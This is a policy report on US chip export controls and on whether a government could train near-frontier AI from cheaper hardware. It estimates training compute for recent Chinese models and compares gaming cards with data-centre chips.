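# Can a determined government build advanced AI from cheap hardware? Costs, limits and the value of chip export controls

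## What do chip controls deny, and why might cheap hardware matter?

Export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before selling the most capable AI processors, or the machinery and parts for making them, to certain countries. The United States has run the most extensive set of these controls since October 2022, with China as the main target. The founding rule was *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export licences. In it, officials said they wanted to limit China's development of AI and its use of advanced computing for weapons design, military planning, intelligence work and surveillance.

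The rules matter because so few companies supply the hardware. *Beyond Chips*, a review of the controls by the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, cites Stanford University figures showing that chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A government subject to the controls can still buy gaming cards, keep older chips running, or have its own factories make weaker ones, though these may not be an adequate substitute.

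### How to count computing power

Compute is the amount of calculation an AI system uses or has available. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5. Engineers measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, much as drivers measure a journey in kilometres and their speed in kilometres per hour.

Training is the calculation that produces a model. Its largest stage is pre-training, in which a program predicts the next word in a huge number of passages and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, after each batch of predictions. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. A company may train a translation model once, over two months, and every sentence the model translates afterwards is inference. Pre-training needs many chips working in step because they must combine their adjustments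 before the next batch begins, whereas inference for two users can run on separate machines that never communicate. Processing speed usually limits training, while memory speed usually limits inference, according to the think tank Institute for Progress in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

Memory matters because a chip can calculate only with numbers that have reached it. Manufacturers stack high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in layers and place it beside the processor, with a very wide connection between the two. Suppose a model's parameters fill 20 gigabytes and the chip must read all of them to produce each word for a single user. Memory that delivers 1,000 gigabytes a second then allows at most 50 words a second, while 4,000 gigabytes a second allows at most 200 with the same processor.

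HBM also helps distinguish data-centre chips from consumer GPUs, the graphics cards for gaming or desktop use that can also do AI calculations. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) dates the split to 2016, when Nvidia began to put HBM in its data-centre chips; its desktop cards still use GDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory. The top data-centre chips also have fast direct links to their neighbours, because a training chip exchanges results with thousands of others, while a gaming card mostly works alone.

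Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, which measure rated speed relative to Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. By IFP's figures, 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip of late 2025, equal about 760 H100-equivalents. The measure ignores memory, so Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same processor die as the H100, even though its memory is larger and faster.

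A chip's rating is also a ceiling that no real run reaches. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that goes into the model's own calculations while a run is working; the rest is lost to such things as waiting for memory or for other chips. Availability is the share of elapsed time in which the run makes progress, after failures and restarts. The length of a run follows from both:

days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × rated FLOP per second × utilisation × availability × 86,400)

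An illustrative training run of 10^25 FLOP would take just under 12 days on 10,000 chips running at their full rating of 10^15 FLOP per second each, roughly an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation and 90 percent availability, it would take 32 days. If slower links and more frequent breakdowns cut utilisation to 25 percent and availability to 70 percent, it would take 66 days, even though the number of H100-equivalents is the same.

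A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. A frontier-adjacent model matches the best models from no more than about a year earlier, so a frontier-adjacent model in October 2026 would have ranked with the leaders of October 2025. The one-year cutoff is an arbitrary working convention, and a year covers more ground when progress is fast, but without some cutoff nobody could check a claim that a government had got "close".

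### Chips, memory, machinery and rented time

US officials score a chip by its total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. The October 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It also covered such chips from foreign factories that rely on US technology, including Nvidia's, which are made in Taiwan. Officials reviewed most applications for China under a "presumption of denial", in effect a ban. In this report, restricted chips are those subject to such licensing, and the benchmark for any cheaper substitute is a cluster of them, whether bought, rented or smuggled.

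Nvidia responded to the rule with the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same chips as before but with slower links. In October 2023 the Bureau extended the controls to these chips by judging them on processing performance and performance per unit of chip area, and Nvidia released the much weaker H20. The Commerce Department began requiring a licence for H20 exports in the spring of 2025, then approved sales that summer in return for 15 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

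A larger loosening came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that permission to sell the H200 cuts the gap in rated performance between the best Nvidia chip in the United States and the best one open to export from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The number of chips that will arrive is still uncertain, because US officials can refuse any application and Beijing has at times blocked downgraded Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let go.

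In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added separate controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A Chinese company that designs a good AI processor and finds a factory to make it may still lack memory fast enough to supply it with data. Chinese memory makers are developing their own HBM. The memory controls do not cover GDDR, the type used in desktop graphics cards. In 2025, Nvidia said it would develop a chip for China with GDDR instead of HBM, which would make the product more like a desktop card.

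Controls on chipmaking equipment matter more in the long run, since a country that cannot buy chips will try to make them. The October 2022 rule restricted advanced equipment as well as chips, along with help from US citizens and companies to advanced Chinese factories. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), therefore simplifies slightly when it describes the United States blocking first the chips, then the tools for making them, then the components of those tools. After the 2022 rule, the United States negotiated similar limits with Japan and the Netherlands, home to two of the five largest equipment suppliers. The rules of December 2024 added 24 types of equipment, three types of software and 140 more organisations whose purchases need a licence, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on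 Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

Rules on rented computing power have been the least settled part of the controls. A customer who may not import a chip can often rent time on one in a data centre abroad, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that export controls do not prevent this for users who are not themselves under sanctions. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have closed much of this route. It sorted countries into three tiers, set allocations of computing power for most of them, and restricted Chinese customers' use of foreign cloud services, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Under the H200 rule of January 2026, exporters must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the buyer must screen its own customers. The House of Representatives has also passed a Remote Access Security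 Act, which would extend export-control law to remote use in general.

### A price penalty or a quantity cap

A control can raise the price of each unit of compute, or it can cap the number of units. Both make AI hardware harder to get, but their effects on a very wealthy buyer differ greatly.

The H200 arrangement combines a price penalty with a quantity cap. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) announced a 25 percent tariff on chips of this class. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the chips come from Taiwan and must pass through the United States for testing before they go on to China, so the government collects the tariff when they enter the country. If Nvidia passes on the whole charge, a $1 billion order costs $1.25 billion.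 The licence rule also limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If US customers have received a million H200s, Chinese customers can receive at most 500,000, whatever price they offer.

Inferior hardware also raises the price of computing power, because the buyer needs more chips to do the same work. An H200 is almost six times as powerful as an H20, so six H20s match it before any loss of utilisation. IFP estimates that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50 percent more than an equally capable one built from Blackwell chips, Nvidia's next generation. Del Sozzo and colleagues find a larger gap, with the best Blackwell chip offering 2.57 times the H200's rated performance per dollar and 5.16 times the H20's. A rich buyer can afford the difference under either estimate. The estimates differ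 partly because the official performance rating credits Blackwell with its fastest mode, which uses 4-bit numbers, while IFP compares the chips on 8-bit numbers, which it considers more realistic for training.

Quantity makes the larger difference. IFP calculates that if no US chips reached China, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips produced in 2026. With unlimited H200 sales, that lead would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, even though Chinese buyers would still pay the premium. The range is wide because it depends on guesses about Chinese demand and how soon US companies will use 4-bit training, and IFP published the estimate before the 50 percent cap existed. Even so, it is hard to dispute that unlimited H200 sales would shrink the US lead.

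Cheap hardware might matter because the official score applies to one chip at a time, while a cluster's power depends on how many chips it has and how well they work together. If weaker chips are plentiful and can run in a large cluster, a ban on the best chips only raises the price of computing power, since the government can buy more of the weaker ones and accept the waste. But when domestic factories lack equipment or memory, for example, the weaker chips are scarce too, and the ban limits computing power whatever the government's budget.

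### What a government can afford that a firm cannot

A firm must expect to recover what it spends. If its rivals can train an equivalent model for two-thirds of the cost, it will struggle to match their prices or satisfy its investors, and it may drop the project. A government that wants the model for its army or intelligence services can run at a loss indefinitely, as it does with most weapons, and it can also cover the losses of firms that do the work. IFP expects the Chinese state to absorb at least part of the 50 percent premium and allows for up to $15 billion of subsidy in its H200 scenarios.

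Electricity is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Less efficient chips use more power for the same work, but an extra 100 megawatts around the clock, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $70 million a year. A state that owns its utilities can charge a favoured data centre less, or nothing, but it still needs the generating capacity and the grid connection.

Directing scarce chips to a single project is the one advantage that also helps against a quantity cap. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have about 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. It argued for watching whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to keep up, rather than watching these totals. The largest US training cluster in its comparison had about 100,000 chips, or some 2 percent of the Chinese total. The arithmetic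 is sound, but most of China's chips are not sitting unused in government hands. They are of several incompatible kinds, many belong to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and taking them would leave other work short of chips. CSIS itself expects the method to fail once a single frontier model needs millions of chips.

Governments can also wait. Half the chips will finish the same training run in twice the time, if nothing else changes, and a ministry with no product launch to meet may not mind. But it can wait only so long if it wants a frontier-adjacent model, because the leading models keep improving. A two-year run on weak hardware may produce the model its planners specified and still leave them more than a year behind the frontier when it ends.

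### Which governments

The governments at issue are those to which US officials normally refuse to license exports of restricted chips. China is by far the most capable of them. Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and others face similar denials but have no comparable chip industry, so they are largely limited to chips they can buy, smuggle or rent.

Most of the evidence comes from China because it has tried nearly every way of getting computing power at once. It has restricted chips stockpiled before the bans, downgraded Nvidia chips, smuggled hardware, Huawei processors and access to foreign data centres, and its laboratories publish enough about their models for outsiders to judge them. But most of this evidence concerns companies such as DeepSeek, which compete for customers and choose the best hardware they can get. Nobody has documented a Chinese state project that gathers chips regardless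 of cost. CSIS expects Beijing to hide such a project, perhaps by passing off its power use as an aluminium smelter's, and suggests that Washington might learn of a major advance only one or two years later.

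## How much computing does near-frontier AI require?

The size of such a project, and how hard it would be to hide, depends first on how much calculation its model needs. Engineers usually estimate that amount with a short formula:

training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, typically a word or part of one. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process a given token. For each token in training, the model does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to make its prediction, then about four more operations to work out how that parameter should change. Training a model with 1 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

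Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, trained its LongCat-2.0 model on domestically made chips. The model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion tokens. The formula multiplies these two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) gives the same estimate in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

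The compute used to train Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is harder to estimate because Moonshot has not said how many tokens it used. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters. Cunningham estimates about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming 35 trillion tokens, the number used for LongCat. The formula gives 2.2 × 10^25 on those inputs, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty about tokens. Moonshot trained its previous model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). If K3 used the same number, its pre-training took about 1 × 10^25 FLOP, while 60 trillion tokens would put it near 4 × 10^25.

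The formula also leaves out some work, such as attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, so Cunningham treats his results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The omission probably matters less for K3 than for older designs. With standard attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the work, but *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that three-quarters of K3's attention layers use a variant for which the work only doubles.

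### Why a model with trillions of parameters can be cheap to train

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and LongCat has 1.6 trillion, far more than the active counts in the formula. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which split much of each layer into many small networks called experts. A small part of the model, called a router, scores the experts for every token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. K3's router picks 16 experts out of 896, and two shared experts process every token. The other experts aren't used for that token, so they add nothing to the computing it requires. Including the parts that process every token, K3 uses about 3.7 percent of its parameters at a time.

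Cunningham calculates that training LongCat would have taken about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, 33 times as much as it did, if the model had used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token. Using only some of them lets a developer train a model with far more parameters than it could with the same computing power if every token used them all. A model that did use them all would probably have been better than LongCat, so the saving for equal performance is probably less than 33-fold.

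All of K3's parameters must still fit in memory, because the next token may need any of them. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about as much as ten H200s can hold, and training requires several times more memory. The experts are also spread over many chips, so tokens must constantly move between chips. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's announcement of the model, recommends running K3 on groups of at least 64 closely linked processors. A mixture-of-experts design therefore eases a shortage of processing speed but makes fast memory and fast links more important. The export controls restrict high-bandwidth memory too.

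### From GPT-4 to the largest known run

| Model | Year | Estimated training FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Outside estimate |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 3 × 10^24 | Formula, with published inputs |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate |
| LongCat-2.0 | 2026 | 1 × 10^25 | Formula, with published inputs |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.4 × 10^25 | Formula, with an assumed token count |

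Training K3 appears to have taken about as much computing as training OpenAI's GPT-4 did three years earlier, although K3 is far more capable. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 20 times as much. Its training run is the largest known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends. Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

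No public compute estimate exists for the leading closed models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 4 would suggest about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the middle of 2026, but there are reasons to doubt that figure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls a claim that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP dubious, and explains that such a run would tie up a company's chips for months. Companies have also found other ways to improve their models, including training them to reason at length before they answer. Any figure for the compute gap between K3 and the best closed models is therefore a guess.

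Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but in Moonshot's own tests K3 beats Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both 2026 models, on most tasks. *On Kimi K3*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks overstate the model's ability and that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's capabilities index puts it exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Even if its benchmark results are discounted heavily, K3 very likely matches the best models of July 2025, which makes it frontier-adjacent. The case for LongCat is weaker. Meituan reports that it scores slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on one coding benchmark, but Cunningham reports that third-party tests place it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

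In mid-2026, a very skilled team could reach near-frontier performance with a final pre-training run of perhaps 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is still large by most governments' standards. South Korea's state-backed "sovereign AI" project, which can buy Nvidia chips lawfully, planned its A.X K2 model around 512 B200s running for about 70 days, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that comes to roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the estimate for K3.

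Moonshot relied on more compute as well as greater efficiency to improve on K2. It says K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but K3 also used about seven times as much compute, if the guess about its token count is right.

### Experiments, failures and post-training

The formula excludes the computing used for experiments, unreleased models and post-training. Because a laboratory doesn't know in advance which design will work, it trains small versions to compare designs and mixtures of data, repeats the promising tests at larger scale, and sometimes trains a full model that it decides not to release. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. For K3, Moonshot trained nine specialised "teacher" models and combined their skills in a single model.

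Cunningham estimates that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of a programme's compute. The best evidence comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies had disclosed their research spending on compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the compute used to train the models each firm had released, converted it into dollars using assumed utilisation rates and rental prices, and divided by the firm's total research spending on compute. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax.

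The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40 percent of the training cost behind it is a rough estimate for one video model. Without that family of models, the share falls to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a higher share of calculation than of spending. Spending is still the more useful measure for a government deciding how many chips to gather, because a chip waiting for a failed experiment to restart is unavailable for other work.

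If the final run takes between a tenth and a fifth of the chip time, a programme like K3's uses as much chip time in total as a run of 1.2 to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster that could finish the final run in two months would be busy for 10 to 20 months in all.

A government that follows others might need less computing, because it can read Moonshot's technical report, inspect the published model and skip ideas that are known to fail. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence for this effect. MiniMax devotes a larger share to final runs than OpenAI does, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and none of them was trying to copy a single model as cheaply as possible.

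### How fast does the bill fall?

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls as developers find better algorithms and data. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, matching it a year from now would take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the low rate and 1.7 × 10^24 at the high rate. After two years, the low and high estimates differ by a factor of 400.

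Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The low figure is from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which used data on how well language models predicted text between 2012 and 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, not counting gains from post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects two similar figures: a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and a threefold rate that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

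The high figure comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and scores each by its average result on ten benchmarks. For each score, it measures how fast the least compute used to reach that score fell over time. The median rate across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title.

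This is a catch-up rate, which tracks how efficiently later developers reach a level that somebody has already reached. They can train on the earlier model's outputs, a technique called distillation, and they know that the goal is achievable. The rate also includes post-training. It is more relevant than the older studies to a government trying to match an existing capability.

The estimate is uncertain. Rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, explained the result. When the author removed them, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. But developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes later models look better than they are. Reasoning models also shift some computing from training to inference,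 which this method does not count. The author forecasts a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Other estimates fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found that the computing required fell 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, but it calls its method "quite unreliable". Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, also estimates about 10-fold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. A 10-fold yearly reduction is a sensible central guess, but any conclusion drawn from it should also hold at 3-fold.

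A government with little compute may also benefit less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new model designs in small experiments and found that some improvements help more as training runs grow. As Ho describes the results, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total saving exceeds 20,000-fold, mostly from two innovations. That extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, which used at most 10^18 FLOP. If the pattern holds, however, some of what looks like progress over time depends on having more chips, and if a government's chip supply stalled, its costs would fall more slowly than the headline rates imply.

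### Wider access and a moving frontier

Falling costs eventually make any fixed capability affordable, but this alone may not defeat compute controls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of improved compute efficiency. The access effect lowers the investment needed for a given level of performance, so more organisations can reach it. The performance effect raises the performance a given investment can buy, which also benefits the largest investors.

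In their model, hardware determines how much compute an investment buys, and algorithms determine how much performance that compute yields. Suppose some useful or dangerous ability, "Capability X", appears once performance passes a certain level. As efficiency improves, the largest investor reaches X first, then a medium-sized one, and eventually an individual. By then the largest investor has moved well beyond X.

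The simple version assumes that everyone's investment stays constant, that improvements reach everyone equally and that nobody can use a model trained by someone else. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. Rising investment and secret algorithms widen the leader's advantage. Theft or publication of a model's parameters can eliminate the compute barrier for that model. The leader's advantage also shrinks where performance hits a ceiling, as it did in reading handwritten digits, because better models then add little benefit.

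An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how both effects can operate at once. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's run, and a government can manage a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of K3's. Suppose also that the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the government's doubles, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third each year for both.

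| | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed for the dangerous capability | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| Government's largest run | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 |
| Leader's largest run | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^28 |
| Leader's compute as a multiple of the government's | 20 | 50 | 125 |

The government passes the danger level after about 20 months, even though its lag behind the leader grows from 13 months to 20 over that period. It would therefore gain the dangerous capability without ever having counted as frontier-adjacent under the one-year definition.

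In this example, tighter controls that halved the government's compute throughout would delay it by less than five months, and controls that cut its compute to a tenth would delay it by only about 15 months. If the compute needed for the dangerous capability fell tenfold a year instead of threefold, the original 20 months would shrink to 12, and the tenfold cut in compute would add only nine months.

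The example treats the leader and the follower alike, but followers can also learn from leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that this probably couldn't make up for having a tenth of the compute. New ideas spread in both directions, and the gap stays the same when both sides adopt them. Distillation is the exception, because it helps the weaker side more. The evidence suggests that it can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, and by much more on narrow ones. In the example, a fourfold saving would let the follower reach the danger level about nine months sooner. But the leader can limit this by keeping its best models private, and the follower still can't overtake the leader by copying.

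The leader's advantage helps more against some dangers than others. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a company with a stronger model could find and fix software flaws before others use weaker models to exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one had helped design.

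## Could a government train on gaming cards, or on hardware spread over many sites?

Gaming cards are the obvious source of the computing power that a near-frontier training run requires. Factories make them in huge numbers, a top card costs a few thousand dollars, and engineers have built powerful computers from game hardware before, as the US Air Force did with PlayStation consoles. A government would have to collect enough cards and then make them work together, and the second task is probably harder.

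### A forecast from 2024

The most detailed study of the question is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It dates from about 2024, since it treats the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget request for fiscal year 2025 as pending and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as a future model. Some of its forecasts can now be checked.

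IAPS simulated three scenarios in which a Chinese "stockpiler" tries to collect as many high-end gaming cards as possible by 2035. In the baseline, the stockpiler imports cards legally and avoids provoking tighter controls. IAPS considered this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking largely worked and US policy on gaming cards stayed much the same. In the massive-investment scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS used this scenario as an upper bound and called it implausible because US officials would probably react to imports on such a scale. In the improved-enforcement scenario, the stockpiler can import fewer cards legally and has to get some through illicit trade.

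The study concluded that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. Better policy and enforcement might cut that number to about a third, for example from 900,000 cards to roughly 300,000.

IAPS assessed the cards by reviewing the technical literature and interviewing experts in distributed computing. High-end cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times the rated performance per dollar. However, IAPS estimated that a data-centre chip would train large models about three times as fast as a card in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. At a tenth of the price, a card would still do more than three times as much training per dollar as a data-centre chip if it ran at a third of the speed, and twice as much at a fifth of the speed. These calculations leave out servers, networking and electricity,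 which all cost more per unit of work when each processor does less.

IAPS concluded that Chinese developers could use the stockpile to quickly replicate GPT-4 and, within five years, to do a training run as large as the one IAPS expected for GPT-5, but not to keep up with the frontier. The stockpile would also probably supply at most a fifth as much computing power as chips from China's own factories. IAPS therefore expected Chinese developers to lose interest in gaming cards, except as a stopgap, if domestic chips and their software improved enough.

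That last forecast has held up so far. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips, while the public evidence on gaming cards still covers only small or moderate workloads, as it did when IAPS wrote the study. But the study's measure of what the computing could achieve now looks too low. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appears to have taken about as much compute as GPT-4, so a government with enough cards to replicate a 2023 model could in principle have trained a near-frontier one in 2026, if it had Moonshot's methods and the cards worked well together.

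### Why the cards train slowly

Nvidia's published specifications show how much the two kinds of hardware differ. The computing speeds below are for 16-bit numbers with results added at 32-bit precision, as is usual in training. The link speeds include traffic in both directions.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Gaming card | Gaming card | Data-centre chip | Data-centre chip |
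| Speed, trillion FLOP per second | 165 | 210 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 24 | 32 | 80 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 1,008 | 1,792 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Link to other chips, gigabytes per second | 64 | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Maximum power, watts | 450 | 575 | 700 | 1,000 |

On these ratings, which ignore time spent waiting for data, an H100 is 4.7 times as fast as an RTX 5090, and a B200 is nearly 11 times as fast. The threefold gap that IAPS forecast for 2025 therefore looks too small, at least for ordinary 16-bit training. The RTX 5090 can double its speed by adding up results at 16-bit precision, but rounding errors then build up and can spoil a long training run.

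Nvidia chose this limit. Its RTX PRO 6000 workstation card uses the same processor design but does not slow down in the same way. IAPS had noted that chip companies have a commercial reason to keep cheap cards from competing with their data-centre products, and that Nvidia had already restricted the AI performance of some cards. It also warned that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only AI hardware that US companies could sell in China.

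Memory is a bigger obstacle than speed, because a buyer can make up for slow chips by training for longer, but not for too little memory. In standard training, chips store about 16 bytes for each parameter: the parameter itself, a more precise copy of it, its latest adjustment and two running averages of past adjustments. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of K3, would need about 45 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,400 RTX 5090s or 250 B200s. Intermediate results need further space. Developers can save memory by storing some of these numbers less precisely, but they would still need about 5.6 times as many RTX 5090s as B200s.

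Memory bandwidth is a smaller handicap. The RTX 5090 has just over half the bandwidth of an H100 but only about a fifth of its computing speed, so bandwidth is less likely to limit it. The card does rather well at inference, where bandwidth usually matters most, as long as the whole model fits in its 32 gigabytes of memory.

Slow links between cards are the worst problem for a large model. If K3 is spread over 1,400 cards, they must exchange intermediate results throughout every training step. An H100 does this through dedicated links, while an RTX 5090 has only the computer's general-purpose expansion slot, which is about a seventh as fast. Mixture-of-experts models such as K3 depend especially heavily on fast links, so the design that most reduces the computation in a near-frontier run is badly suited to gaming cards. A government could put less strain on the links by training a smaller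 model that uses all its parameters for every token, but it would lose much of that reduction in computation.

Among the more mundane difficulties, IAPS lists driver software, the physical shape of the cards and the lack of manufacturer support, because Nvidia's driver licence forbids using many of these cards in data centres. It judged all of these manageable with a substantial engineering effort. That seems right for a government, since losing warranty cover might deter a small firm but not an army.

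The run-length formula gives rough training times for a large cluster. If a government had 100,000 RTX 5090s running at 20 percent utilisation and 70 percent availability, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 40 days, and one of K3's estimated size about 95. If slow links cut utilisation to 5 percent, the smaller run would take more than five months. The chips' rated speed is high enough in either case, but utilisation is uncertain because no developer is known to have trained a large model on anything like 100,000 gaming cards.

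### Price, legal status and diversion

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999, and retailers have often charged much more. At the launch price, 100,000 cards would cost $200 million, not including the computers to run them. For comparison, one order in a recent US smuggling case was for 27 H100 servers, at about $7.6 million. If each server held the usual eight chips, each H100 cost about $35,000, including its share of the server.

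Restricted hardware costs still more inside China. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips*, reported that black-market prices for Blackwell products had reached $1.1 million, about twice the original cost. That price is presumably for a complete server. The premium makes gaming cards more attractive, unless their prices in China have risen as much.

Exporters need a licence to sell high-end gaming cards to China, but the cards can qualify for an exception, at the Bureau's discretion, if the manufacturer did not design or market them for data centres. This test is based on the manufacturer's purpose, but a buyer with a different purpose gets the same processor. IAPS recommended keeping the test for the time being because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not get round. It also wanted officials to deny the exception to buyers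 on US blacklists and for any future card highly suited to large AI workloads.

Technical thresholds can also cover products that officials may not have meant to control. *A Growing Yard*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the chip controls already covered several general-purpose processors. Thirteen of Intel's server processors appeared to need the same exception as high-end gaming cards.

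The RTX 5090 shows how quickly a card's export status can change. Nvidia announced it together with a weaker version for China, the RTX 5090 D. Soon after the launch, the United States tightened its rules and sales of the D version had to stop, according to *Nvidia humilié ?* in the French edition of Tom's Hardware. Nvidia replaced it with the RTX 5090 D v2, which has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. Telepolis' *Chiny zatrzasnęły drzwi. Najbardziej ucierpi na tym NVIDIA* adds that Nvidia narrowed the connection to the memory from 512 bits to 384. With the same type of memory, that lowers the bandwidth by a quarter, to about 1,340 gigabytes a second.

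Both outlets report that Chinese workshops have refitted some of these cards with 48 gigabytes of memory, more than the original RTX 5090 has. The refit removes much of the handicap that Nvidia built in to make the card less attractive for AI, but it does not improve the links between cards.

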